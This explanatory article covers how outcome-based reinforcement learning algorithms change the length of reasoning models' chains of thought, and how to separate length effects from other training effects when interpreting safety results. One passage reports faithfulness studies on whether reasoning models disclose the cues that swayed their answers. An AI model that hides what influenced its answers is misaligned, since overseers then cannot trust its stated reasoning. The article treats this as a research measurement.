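# How reinforcement learning sets the length of AI reasoning, and what that means for safety findings

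## Why reasoning length is an outcome of training

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, called a chain of thought, before it gives an answer. Developers get models to write long, useful chains of thought mainly through reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the model produces many attempts, a program or another model scores them, and an algorithm makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The chain of thought often grows during this training, sometimes to many thousands of words, even when the reward contains no term for length.

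This growth complicates safety research. A model that has had more reinforcement learning may refuse harmful requests more often than its predecessor, or disclose less of what influenced its answers. It may also write far more before it answers, and the extra writing alone could change the behavior. To tell whether training changed the behavior directly or by lengthening the reasoning, researchers need some idea of what sets the length.

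### One problem from prompt to reward

Suppose a model in training receives the prompt "What is 17 × 24?". Software cuts the prompt into tokens, the word pieces that a language model takes in and puts out. A common short word is usually one token, while a long number may take several. OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download, use a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text.

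The policy is the trained model, viewed as a rule for choosing the next token. The term comes from reinforcement learning, where a policy gives the probability of each available action in a given situation. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the situation is the question plus everything the model has written so far, and the action is the next token.

A model multiplying 17 by 24 might write "17 × 20 is 340, 17 × 4 is 68, and the total is 408." It then writes a marker that ends the reasoning, the answer 408, and a token that ends the response. Everything before the marker is the chain of thought, and the number of tokens in it is the reasoning length. The complete response, including the chain of thought, is a rollout. Because the software draws tokens at random, rollouts from the same prompt can differ. In a second rollout, the model may reach 408 and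 then divide by 24 as a check before ending its reasoning. In a third, it may incorrectly add 340 and 68 to get 398 and stop there.

Outcome-based reinforcement learning rewards each rollout based only on its final result. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning models on mathematics problems, giving a reward of 1 to an answer that matched the reference and 0 to any other answer. Under this scheme, the first two rollouts above would receive the same reward, although one is perhaps twice as long as the other, and the third would receive 0. The algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, which are the numbers that make up the model, to make rollouts like the successful ones more likely and rollouts like the failed one less likely. Each adjustment is one training step.

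Checkers of this kind make mistakes. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) describes a checker that compares strings of characters and so rejects 1/e² − 1/6 when the reference answer is (6 − e²)/(6e²), which is the same number. But even a perfect checker would not reward reasoning for being longer or shorter. Any change in length under such a reward comes indirectly, from which kinds of rollout succeed and how the algorithm weights their tokens.

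### Where a chain of thought stops

There is no separate dial inside the model for length. The marker that closes the reasoning is itself a token, with a probability at every position, and the chain of thought ends when the software draws that token or when the token budget runs out. Write h₁ for the probability of the marker at the first position, h₂ for its probability at the second if the chain has got that far, and so on. The probability that the chain closes at exactly the nth position is then

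(1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − hₙ₋₁) × hₙ.

If the marker had a 1 in 500 probability at every position, the average chain would be 500 tokens long. At 1 in 2,000, the average would be 2,000 tokens, so lowering the probability by 0.15 percentage points would make the average chain four times as long. Lengths would also vary widely by chance. At 1 in 500, with the same model and the same question, about 18% of chains would end within the first 100 tokens and about 14% would run past 1,000. In real models the probability varies by position. It is very low in the middle of a calculation and much higher once the text has stated a result. Small changes in these probabilities still have a large effect on length, and these are the probabilities that training changes.

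The prompt also affects reasoning length, and its influence is detectable before the reasoning begins. In *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained linear predictors to estimate the length of the chain of thought from several open models' activations just before the first reasoning token. For a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, predicted and actual lengths on a set of mathematics questions had a correlation of 0.84. Shifting the activations along a direction that separates hard questions from easy ones made the chains longer or shorter, depending on the shift, and the researchers traced this effect to the score of the token that ends the reasoning. The correlation pools questions from five levels of difficulty, so a good part of it may come from distinguishing hard questions from easy ones. The predictor also cannot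 explain differences in length between two rollouts on the same question, because its input depends only on the question.

Settings also account for some of the reasoning length. The sampling temperature, which sharpens or flattens the probabilities before each draw, can change when the marker appears. A cap on output can cut the reasoning off. In its guide to reasoning models, OpenAI warns developers that a response may hit its cap before any visible answer appears, and recommends that newcomers reserve at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output. An average taken under a tight cap understates how long the policy would have reasoned without it.

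### Three things that people call "more reasoning"

OpenAI introduced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. *Learning to reason with LLMs* reported that the model's accuracy rose with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent thinking on each question. Discussions of reasoning models often treat these two separate factors as one. Developers have since added a third, a control that users can set.

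RL compute is the computation a developer uses for reinforcement learning, which changes a model's weights. Researchers often track it by the number of training steps, and in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), adding more means making further passes over the same training prompts. Whether more RL compute also lengthens the chain of thought depends partly on the training data. In *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026), researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct with the same algorithm on different data. Its responses grew longer when it trained on the ViRL39k dataset together with a set of mathematics problems, but their length collapsed when it trained on ViRL39k alone. More RL compute is therefore poor evidence, by itself, that a model reasons at greater length.

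The length of a chain of thought is a property of the output, and it can increase without further training. Harder questions often produce longer chains. OpenAI says its current models generate from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, depending on the problem.

The effort setting controls how much a deployed model reasons without changing its weights, and typically has values such as low, medium and high. In the gpt-oss models, it is a phrase such as "Reasoning: low" in the system prompt, the instructions that precede the user's question. OpenAI reports that a higher level increases the average length of the chain of thought. On the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong secondary-school students, gpt-oss-120b without tools scored 50.4% at low effort, 80.0% at medium and 92.5% at high.

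This control may change more than the length of the reasoning. OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models to respond to the three levels, so the keyword in the prompt can trigger any habit that training attached to it, not only longer reasoning. Anthropic's *Effort*, the documentation for the equivalent control on its Claude models, describes effort as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". Effort affects every token the model produces, and at lower effort the model makes fewer and terser calls to outside tools. The same level can also produce different amounts of thinking on different models, as Anthropic tells developers is the case for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. A safety comparison that runs two models at "high" may therefore still compare reasoning of quite different lengths.

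### The length curve of DeepSeek-R1-Zero

Interest in reasoning length as a product of training comes largely from a graph that DeepSeek published in January 2025. The company made DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an experimental model, by applying reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model of 671 billion parameters, without the usual first stage in which a model learns to imitate worked examples. DeepSeek prompted the model to put its reasoning inside one pair of tags and its answer inside another. The reward had two equally weighted parts, one for a correct answer and one for using the tags properly, and neither depended on length.

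Each training step used 32 questions with 16 rollouts apiece, and the run lasted 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million rollouts. During the run, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's average score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The average length of its responses to the training questions also rose, and *DeepSeek-R1* describes "a steady increase in thinking time throughout training". The measured length covers the whole response, but this makes little difference because the model gave only the final answer after its reasoning.

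DeepSeek's researchers read the growth as a sign that the model was acquiring better methods. Longer responses contained more checking and more alternative approaches, and at one point in training the model suddenly began using the word "wait" much more often when reviewing its own work. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, September 2025), a later version of the work, kept this reading and attributed the growth only to "intrinsic adaptation rather than external modifications".

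That wording is hard to reconcile with the cap on response length during training. Until step 8,200, the software cut off any response at 32,768 tokens. DeepSeek then doubled the cap to 65,536, and *DeepSeek-R1* attributes a significant jump in both response length and performance to this change. At least part of the growth in length therefore resulted from a decision by the engineers. The jump suggests that the extra room improved the model's accuracy, though training continued under the new cap and the two effects are difficult to separate after that point. Two months after the January paper, Liu and colleagues argued that some of the growth may come from another source, the formula that the training algorithm optimizes.

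The general pattern has held up since, with qualifications. *Mitigating the Length-Scaling Tax with Online Distillation* (2026) reports that average response length again grew steadily through training while overall accuracy improved. On fixed sets of easy questions, however, responses kept getting longer from one saved version of the model to the next while accuracy stayed largely stable, so the extra tokens do not appear to have produced more correct answers there. Developers have also become less willing to let length grow without limit. The training recipe in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* normally allows 12,288 tokens for thinking, and when a chain of thought gets too long, the software inserts a phrase that forces it to end.

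### Which change explains the behavior

*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), an early study of whether reasoning models give honest accounts of their answers, compared reasoning models with ordinary ones on prompts that contained a cue toward a particular answer. The reasoning models' chains of thought were often two to five times as long. With one type of cue, the median was 3,394 characters for DeepSeek-R1 and 1,619 for DeepSeek's non-reasoning model. On "Are you sure?" prompts, however, R1's median was shorter, at 675 characters against 1,739. A model that writes more has more opportunities to mention the cue. If it does mention the cue more often, the cause could be the extra length, or training could have made disclosure more likely in a chain of any length.

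In *BiasTrace* (2026), a study of social bias in model answers, gpt-oss-120b averaged 24 reasoning tokens at low effort and 86 at medium, and it gave fewer biased answers at medium. Extra reinforcement learning cannot have caused that difference, because both sets of answers came from the same weights. But the effort keyword may have changed more than the length of the reasoning. The median at low effort was zero tokens, so the comparison is also largely between some reasoning and none.

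Most safety findings about reinforcement learning lack even this much control. Suppose an early version of a model averages 1,000 reasoning tokens and gives harmful answers to 12% of test requests, while a later version averages 4,000 tokens and gives them to 6%. The later version has had more reinforcement learning and also reasons for longer. Both differences may contribute to the drop in harmful answers, and estimating each one's share takes some arithmetic. If the improvement comes from length, a developer who cuts reasoning to save money, or a user who selects low effort, may lose it. If it comes from whatever else the model learned, it should largely survive the cut, but having the earlier version reason for longer would do little to make it safer.

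## How outcome-based training changes reasoning length

Several features of outcome-based training can make a later version of a model reason for longer, but some of them shorten its reasoning under other conditions.

### When longer attempts succeed more often

The simplest reason outcome-based training can lengthen reasoning is that longer rollouts are sometimes correct more often. Suppose half of a model's rollouts on a hard problem are 500 tokens long and 30% of these are correct, while the other half are 1,500 tokens long and 50% are correct. The average rollout has 1,000 tokens, but the average correct rollout has 1,125, so training that makes correct rollouts more likely raises the average length. If the success rates were reversed, the average correct rollout would have 875 tokens, and the same training would shorten the reasoning.

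*Logic-RL* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports a training run that fits this account. The researchers trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on fewer than 5,000 puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The reward depended only on the format and the answer. Average output rose almost linearly from 500 tokens to 2,000 over the first 1,000 steps. By the end of training, average accuracy on puzzles with two to eight people had risen from 19% to 89%. Responses containing "verify" or "re-evaluate" earned higher answer scores than those without, so at least some of the extra text may have been useful checking. Responses containing "recheck" scored lower, and the researchers suspect that the word signals uncertainty about the answer.

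Whether extra reasoning increases reward depends partly on the training data. For example, one vision-language model reasoned at greater length only when its training included a set of mathematics problems. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* attributes the difference to the more complex reasoning that those problems require.

Correct answers are usually shorter than wrong ones. Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, tested a small model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, its correct answers averaged 3,518 tokens and its incorrect answers 11,519. But these averages pool all the questions, and hard questions tend to produce both longer attempts and more errors. Longer attempts could therefore still do better on any given question. To tell which way the reward pushes length,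 we need to compare correct and incorrect attempts at the same question.

### How GRPO weights long and short rollouts

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that scores each rollout against others for the same question. The software samples a group of G rollouts and a checker gives each one a reward, Rᵢ. The rollout's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation:

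Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / std(R).

In a group with both correct and wrong answers, the correct ones have positive advantages and the wrong ones negative. If all the answers are correct, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the group gives no signal about which rollouts to prefer. Training adjusts the model's weights to increase the average, over questions, of

(1/G) Σᵢ (1/|oᵢ|) Σₜ min( ρᵢₜ Aᵢ , clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aᵢ ).

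Here |oᵢ| is the number of tokens in rollout i. The ratio ρᵢₜ is the probability of the rollout's tth token under the updated policy, divided by its probability under the policy that produced the rollout. The min and clip functions limit how much the objective can gain from moving a token's probability in one round of updates. At the start of the round every ratio equals 1, so these functions have no effect. Some versions also subtract a KL penalty for drifting away from the starting model.

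The factor 1/|oᵢ| causes a length bias. For example, a group of four rollouts might have correct answers of 200 and 800 tokens and wrong answers of 400 and 1,600 tokens. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, with a mean and standard deviation of 0.5. The advantages are therefore +1 for the correct answers and −1 for the wrong ones. The table shows the weight on each token, leaving out the factor 1/G that all four rollouts share.

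| Rollout | Tokens | Weight per token, GRPO | Weight per token, Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 200 | +0.005 | +0.00025 |
| Correct | 800 | +0.00125 | +0.00025 |
| Wrong | 400 | −0.0025 | −0.00025 |
| Wrong | 1,600 | −0.000625 | −0.00025 |

Suppose one answer is four times as long as another. If both are correct, GRPO pushes up the probability of each token in the short answer, including the token that ends it, four times as strongly as that of each token in the long one. If both are wrong, it pushes down the probability of each token in the long answer only a quarter as strongly as that of each token in the short one. Over many updates, this makes correct answers shorter and wrong answers longer.

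Liu and colleagues identified this bias and proposed a correction, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), which does not divide by the rollout's length or the group's standard deviation. Instead of the length, the software divides by a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens allowed in a response. The last column of the table assumes a constant of 2,000 and advantages of +0.5 and −0.5, which are not divided by the standard deviation. All tokens in correct answers then have the same weight, and all tokens in wrong answers have the negative of that weight.

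An experiment tested the correction by training a base model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems, once with GRPO and once with Dr. GRPO. Responses grew along with the reward under both, so the bias cannot fully explain longer reasoning. But under GRPO, responses kept growing even as reward gains slowed, while Dr. GRPO limited this growth. Wrong answers on the test problems were also much shorter under Dr. GRPO. A Llama model with additional pretraining in mathematics showed a similar contrast. Dr. GRPO removes both the division by response length and the division by the standard deviation, so these experiments do not show how much of the effect comes from the length term alone. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that the model almost always or almost never solves, which could also affect length.

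Researchers disagree about how much the bias matters in ordinary GRPO. If k of N rollouts are correct, each correct one has an advantage of √((N − k)/k) and each wrong one has −√(k/(N − k)), so the advantages in a group sum to zero. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* points to this kind of balance and concludes that the effect on GRPO training is not very significant. The algebra suggests that the pressure toward short correct answers offsets some of the pressure toward long wrong ones. But the Dr. GRPO experiments are more direct evidence, and they showed a visible difference in length.

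Fatemi and colleagues object that a longer response has a larger divisor but also more terms in the sum. They are right that the token weights add up to the same total, since 200 tokens at 0.005 each and 800 tokens at 0.00125 each both sum to 1. But the probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so an update must apply the same scale to every token in every rollout to increase the expected reward without favoring any length. Liu and colleagues derive this equal scaling, and GRPO departs from it.

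Their own explanation concerns the token that ends a response. When the advantage is negative, lowering that token's probability reduces the loss that training minimizes, and a model less likely to stop will write more. This argument does not depend on the division by length. But it leaves out that the same step also lowers the probability of every other token in the wrong answer, and some of that probability can shift to ending the response earlier.

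GRPO gives every token in a correct answer the same advantage, whether it helped the solution or belonged to a pointless detour. *RL in Name Only?* (Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues, 2025) attributes growing responses to this uniform credit combined with the scaling by length. The scaling is probably the main cause. Uniform credit makes learning noisier because it also rewards useless tokens, but Dr. GRPO gives uniform credit too, and its expected update has no built-in preference for length.

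### PPO and the sign of the reward

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is an older algorithm that compares a response with a prediction instead of with other rollouts. A second network, the value model, estimates how much reward an unfinished response will eventually earn. Write V(sₜ) for its estimate at position t and rₜ for the reward there, which is zero until the last token. The error in the estimate at that position is

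δₜ = rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ),

and the token's advantage is a fading sum of this error and the later ones:

Aₜ = δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …

Developers often set λ to 0.95. The final reward then has about 36% of its full influence 20 tokens before the end and less than 1% at 100 tokens before the end. Summed over all positions, its influence is about 1/(1 − λ), or 20, times the final error, however long the response is.

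Fatemi and colleagues assume that the software averages the loss over the T tokens of the response, and that the value model's estimates change only slightly from one token to the next. They then show that the average loss is roughly proportional to

−R / (T(1 − λ)),

where R is the final reward minus the value model's last estimate. For a wrong answer with R = −0.5, this gives 0.01 at 1,000 tokens and 0.001 at 10,000, so a longer wrong answer has a lower loss. For a correct answer with R = +1, it gives −0.02 and −0.002, so the shorter answer has the lower loss. On this account, training on problems that the model keeps failing lengthens its responses, and training on problems that it can solve shortens them.

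The formula depends on the length T only because the software averages the token losses over the response. If it summed them instead, as PPO's published objective does, the main term would be −R/(1 − λ) at every length. Liu and colleagues examined five popular open-source PPO implementations and found that all of them averaged over the response, a practice that predates GRPO. They suspect it came from pretraining code, where every sequence has the same length and averaging does no harm. The explanations for PPO and GRPO therefore both depend largely on this averaging, and other groups' PPO runs that reproduced DeepSeek's growth in length are not independent of the bias.

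Fatemi and colleagues tested the first half of their prediction on four Olympiad problems that their small model had never solved despite extensive sampling. Every attempt earned a reward of −0.5. During PPO training, response length rose and the loss fell. The falling loss is weaker evidence than they suggest, because a loss with length in its denominator will fall whenever length rises, whatever the cause. But since no attempt succeeded, the responses cannot have grown longer because longer ones solved more problems.

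Whether hard problems lengthen reasoning depends on the algorithm. When a model was trained with GRPO on four unsolvable problems, it soon collapsed to outputs of fewer than 80 tokens. Every attempt failed, so every advantage was zero and only the KL penalty remained. The outputs probably became shorter because short outputs incur a smaller penalty.

To test the second half of the prediction, they used three sets of four competition problems on which the model initially succeeded 37.5%, 25% and 16% of the time. Under both PPO and GRPO, accuracy rose and responses became shorter on all three sets. In another experiment, PPO training on eight mathematics problems cut the same model's average response on MATH-500 from 4,842 tokens to 1,965, while accuracy fell from 84.2% to 81.0%. Accuracy also fell slightly on two other mathematics tests, but rose from 40.6% to 53.1% on multiple-choice science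 and engineering questions. The researchers had picked versions of the model that gave short and still reasonably accurate responses, so these figures show what such training can achieve, not its typical result.

### Growth on questions the model already solves

Training can also lengthen responses to questions that provide no training signal. In *Anti-Length Shift*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected questions that a model answered correctly in every rollout at the start of GRPO training. These questions contributed nothing to the update, because their advantages were all zero and this version of GRPO had no KL penalty. Responses to them still grew longer as training went on.

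The researchers saw the same growth on test questions, which were never used in training. It therefore can't be explained only by training questions that the model always solved at first, even though these might later produce an occasional wrong rollout and so regain a signal. The researchers also saw the growth when they trained the same base model to imitate worked examples instead of using reinforcement learning, so the spread of longer reasoning to easy questions is not specific to reinforcement learning.

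One study attributes the longer responses on easy questions to habits learned on hard ones, which carry over because the same weights handle both. It counted words such as "however" and "wait", which often introduce checking or reconsideration. During training, these words became more common and responses grew longer, both on questions the model always solved and on questions it solved less than 60% of the time. The increase was larger on the hard questions, where an extra check is more likely to help.

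The word counts fit this explanation but do not prove it, because the researchers did not train a comparison model without the hard questions. The explanation also fits a second result: when they cut off only the longest responses to fully solved questions, the model's responses to hard competition problems became much shorter as well. But that training also capped every response at about 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, which may explain part of the change.

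### Runs in which reasoning became shorter

Besides their main run, Xie and colleagues compared two models trained from the same base model with the same algorithm. One model's responses became slightly shorter while its accuracy and reward improved markedly. The other model's responses kept getting longer, but neither its accuracy nor its reward improved. The two runs differed in training settings and data difficulty, so the comparison cannot show what caused each trend or whether extra length would have helped. It shows that accuracy can improve without longer responses, and that longer responses alone are poor evidence of better reasoning.

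Plesner and colleagues also saw the median response shrink in their study of training with imperfect checkers. They trained two open models, Qwen3 8B and GLM4 9B, with GRPO on short Python programming problems and scored each program by the share of tests it passed. As responses got shorter, average scores on held-out problems rose from 0.487 for Qwen3 and 0.609 for GLM4 to 0.884 for both. The trend was similar when the software reversed all the test results for a randomly chosen 10% of rollout groups.

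The cap on response length probably contributed. Training allowed 4,096 tokens, and many early responses reached that limit before giving an answer, sometimes because the reasoning was repetitive. A response without a code block scored −0.25, so a model could improve its score by finishing in time. The researchers did not measure how often responses ran out of tokens, so they could not tell how much of the improvement came from finishing more often and how much from better programming. DeepSeek-R1-Zero had a limit eight times as high from the start, and its responses grew longer during training.

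The choice of training algorithm can also reverse the trend. Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO) is a variant of GRPO intended to make training more stable, especially for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. GRPO computes and clips a probability ratio for each token. GSPO uses one ratio for the whole response:

sᵢ = (probability under the updated policy / probability under the old policy)^(1/|oᵢ|).

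When a ratio passes the clipping limit, the entire response drops out of the update. The exponent also multiplies each token's push by 1/|oᵢ| again. Developers often set a looser limit for increases in probability than for decreases, so clipping removes more wrong responses than correct ones. If it removed both wrong answers from the group of four above, the only remaining weights would be 0.005 for the 200-token answer and 0.00125 for the other correct answer. Little would then offset the pressure toward short correct answers.

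*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* tested this on a vision-language model, changing only the loss function between runs. Responses grew longer under GRPO and shorter under GSPO, which is good evidence that the algorithm can determine whether length rises or falls. The proposed remedy, LUSPO, multiplies each response's contribution by its length, which cancels the division. For a text model with 7 billion parameters, responses to validation questions averaged 3,940 tokens under LUSPO and 2,611 under GSPO. For a 30-billion-parameter model, they averaged 11,014 and 6,757. LUSPO also gave higher accuracy, with the larger model scoring 83.6% on the 2024 AIME, against 76.7% under GSPO. All of these runs penalized responses that came close to the token cap, so they were not purely outcome-based, but the penalty was the same for the algorithms being compared.

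Removing the division by length therefore made responses longer than under GSPO but restrained their growth compared with GRPO. These results are compatible because the division favors short answers among correct ones and long answers among wrong ones, so its net effect depends on how much each kind contributes to the update. GSPO's clipping increases the relative contribution of correct answers, so the division favors shorter responses there.

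The form of the reward also affects reasoning length. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) replaced the correct-or-wrong check with the log of the probability the model assigns to a reference answer after its chain of thought. This reward needs no checker, so it also works for proofs and other long answers. The chain of thought shrank early in training and then recovered on mathematics problems with short answers, but on long-form answers it shrank to almost nothing and never recovered. In a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the average chain on proof questions fell from 474 tokens to 9, including formatting tokens.

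The researchers found a probable cause for the initial drop. Before training, among chains of thought for the same question, longer ones tended to be followed by lower log-probabilities for the reference answer, so the reward favored shorter ones from the start. When the reward was the probability instead of its logarithm, this correlation disappeared, and the early drop also disappeared on the mathematics problems. A stronger KL penalty or a penalty for very short chains prevented the collapse, but the models then performed worse. The researchers say they cannot fully explain why the chains recover on short-answer problems but not on long-form ones.

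### How far the rule holds

More reinforcement learning leads to longer reasoning with some training recipes but not others. The table compares training runs that rewarded correct answers and for which reasoning length is known before and after training. The tests differ between rows, so only the change within a row is meaningful.

| Starting model and training | Tokens before and after | Accuracy before and after |
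|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B on logic puzzles (Xie and colleagues) | 500 → 2,000 | 19% → 89% |
| Qwen 3B on MATH problems (Kwiatkowski and colleagues) | 222 → 452 | 21% → 56% |
| Llama 3B on MATH problems (Kwiatkowski and colleagues) | 327 → 321 | 17% → 43% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on eight problems, average of four tests (Fatemi and colleagues) | 6,848 → 3,119 | 57% → 58% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, further trained as DeepScaleR-Preview, on AIME 2024 (Wu and colleagues) | 15,498 → 9,430 | 30% → 40% |

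The starting model appears to strongly affect how training changes reasoning length. The models in the first three rows began with responses of a few hundred tokens, and two of them learned to write longer ones. The model in the last two rows had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's outputs to write long chains of thought, which further training shortened. The runs also differ in data, algorithm and token cap, so the pattern across the table is only suggestive. The runs in the second and third rows are easier to compare because they used the same reward, algorithm and training problems. Qwen's chain of thought doubled in length while Llama's barely changed, and both models became far more accurate.

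Reasoning is most likely to grow longer during training when a model starts with short responses, trains on problems where extra steps help, and has enough tokens to finish them. An algorithm that penalizes long wrong answers less per token can lengthen it further. A tight token cap, a starting model that is already long-winded, or a loss dominated by correct answers can make reasoning shorter instead. The evidence for causation is strongest for datasets and loss functions, because some comparisons changed only one of them at a time.

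A curve of response length on the training problems may not show how long a model reasons about other questions. In experiments by Wu and colleagues, responses to easy questions grew longer even though they were not rewarded for length. Training on mathematics could similarly lengthen a model's reasoning about harmful requests, even if its training data contained none.

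## Dividing a change in behavior between length and everything else

Reinforcement learning can change a model's behavior by changing how long it reasons and through everything else the model learns. For example, the model may learn to recognize disguised harmful requests or to favor answers that a grader scores highly, and either habit could appear even if its chains of thought are no longer than before.

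In statistics, a mediator is a variable through which a cause has part of its effect. Here the cause is reinforcement learning, the mediator is reasoning length, and the outcome is a behavior such as answering a harmful request. The question the model receives can also affect both how long the model reasons and how it behaves.

Some evidence from models' internal activity suggests that training does more than make reasoning longer. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) tracked models' hidden states, the numbers a model computes at each token, as they worked on programming, mathematics and logic problems. Length distorts measurements of the path these states take, so the researchers first subtracted the part of each measurement that length could predict. After this correction, reasoning-trained models still differed from matched models without such training,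 most clearly on programming problems. These internal differences do not show that the models would behave differently at equal length.

### A worked example

To divide a change in behavior, we can sort a model's responses into groups by reasoning length. The overall rate of any behavior is then

overall rate = Σ (share of responses at that length) × (rate of the behavior at that length),

where the sum runs over all the length groups. The table gives invented figures for a model before and after reinforcement learning, with only two groups.

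| | Share short | Unsafe among short | Share long | Unsafe among long | Unsafe overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 50% | 4% | 50% | 10% | 7.0% |
| After RL | 20% | 6% | 80% | 15% | 13.2% |

The overall rate before training is 0.5 × 4% + 0.5 × 10% = 7%. Afterwards it is 0.2 × 6% + 0.8 × 15% = 13.2%, a rise of 6.2 percentage points. The model gave more long responses, and responses of each length became less safe.

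We can separate the two effects by changing the shares first and then the rates. With the new shares but the old rates, the overall rate would be 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 10 = 8.8%. The move toward long responses therefore accounts for 1.8 points of the change, the length-mix part. The remaining 4.4 points, from 8.8% to 13.2%, are the same-length part. The sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa introduced this kind of calculation in 1955 to explain differences between populations.

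The result depends on how finely we group the responses by length. If "long" means anything over 2,000 tokens, the long responses might average 3,000 tokens before training and 8,000 afterwards. Some of the rise from 10% to 15% could then come from extra length, but the calculation would put all of it in the same-length part. Narrower groups reduce this problem, but each contains fewer responses. And if the earlier model never wrote responses of 8,000 tokens, we have no earlier rate to use at that length.

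### Why the order matters

We could also change the rates first and the shares second. With the old shares and the new rates, the overall rate would be 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 15 = 10.5%. The same-length part is then 3.5 points, and the length-mix part is the remaining 2.7.

Both calculations are correct. They differ because long responses were 6 percentage points more likely than short ones to be unsafe before training and 9 points more likely afterwards. Moving 30% of responses from short to long therefore adds 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 points to the overall unsafe rate at the old gap and 0.3 × 9 = 2.7 points at the new one. The extra 0.9 points arise only when both the lengths and the unsafe rates change, and we attribute them to whichever change we make second. If training had raised both unsafe rates by the same amount, the order would make no difference.

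The better order depends on the decision someone has to make. A developer who plans to cut the new model's reasoning back to its old length should use the 2.7 points, because the cut would apply to a model with the new rates. A researcher who wants to know how the old model would behave if it reasoned for longer should use the 1.8 points. Averaging the two orders gives 2.25 points for length and 3.95 for everything else, but these averages are not the right figures for either purpose.

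The computer scientist Judea Pearl proved a general version of this relationship. According to *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013), the total effect of a change equals its indirect effect, through the mediator, minus the direct effect of the reverse change. In the example, the indirect effect is 1.8 points. The reverse change restores the old rates while keeping the new lengths, which lowers the overall rate by 4.4 points, so the total effect is 1.8 − (−4.4) = 6.2 points. Adding the indirect effect to the direct effect of the original change, 3.5 points, gives only 5.3 points, because it leaves out the 0.9 points that arise only when lengths and rates change together.

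### Hard questions and other confounders

The formula holds for any set of responses, whatever caused their lengths. Its two parts measure causal effects only under further assumptions, which often fail because questions vary in difficulty. As with the pooled averages for correct and wrong answers on MATH-500, hard questions can produce both longer reasoning and more bad answers, even if length itself has no effect.

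In *OckBench* (2025), problems with lower success rates across nine OpenAI reasoning settings generally took more tokens, but token use varied widely on problems that the models almost never solved. In *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025), Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues sampled 20 responses to each question from four open reasoning models and divided the questions into three groups by success rate. On mathematics competition problems, a model with 49 billion parameters averaged 5,700 thinking tokens on the easiest third and 16,600 on the hardest. Its correct answers to the hardest problems were longer, on average, than its wrong answers to the easiest ones.

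To see how this can mislead, suppose that length has no effect on safety. Half of the test requests are straightforward and half are tricky. The model answers 2% of the straightforward requests and 12% of the tricky ones unsafely, however long it reasons. Before training, it gives short reasoning to 80% of the straightforward requests and long reasoning to 80% of the tricky ones. Short responses are then unsafe 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 = 4% of the time and long ones 10% of the time, as in the first row of the table.

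Now suppose that training makes 80% of responses long and changes nothing else. The overall rate stays at 7%, because the requests are the same and length does not affect the rate. But applying the old rates to the new shares still gives 8.8%. The length-mix part would therefore be +1.8 points and the same-length part −1.8, although both true effects are zero. The rates within each length group would change only because the groups now contain different requests.

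The remedy is to sample many responses to each question, do the calculation separately for each question, and average the results. This gives the right answer in the example because the rate at both lengths is 2% for every straightforward request and 12% for every tricky one.

Comparing responses to the same question can give very different results from pooling responses across questions. On the mathematics problems in the study by Hassid and colleagues, the 49-billion-parameter model's shortest response to each question was correct 63.4% of the time, and its longest 28.9%. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) measured each response's length relative to the correct responses to the same question, and found a more mixed pattern. Length made little difference to accuracy on easy questions, which the models nearly always solved, or on the hardest, which they rarely solved. On questions of medium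 difficulty, accuracy was highest near or slightly below the average length of a correct response, and fell when responses were much shorter or much longer.

Even these comparisons do not prove that length changed the outcome. A model that makes a mistake in its reasoning may write a longer response as it tries to recover, so the mistake would cause both the length and the wrong answer. Hassid and colleagues found that even among responses of similar length, correct ones usually contained fewer backtracking words such as "wait", which fits this explanation. In safety tests, the behavior could determine the length, since a model that decides early to refuse a request may have little left to think about.

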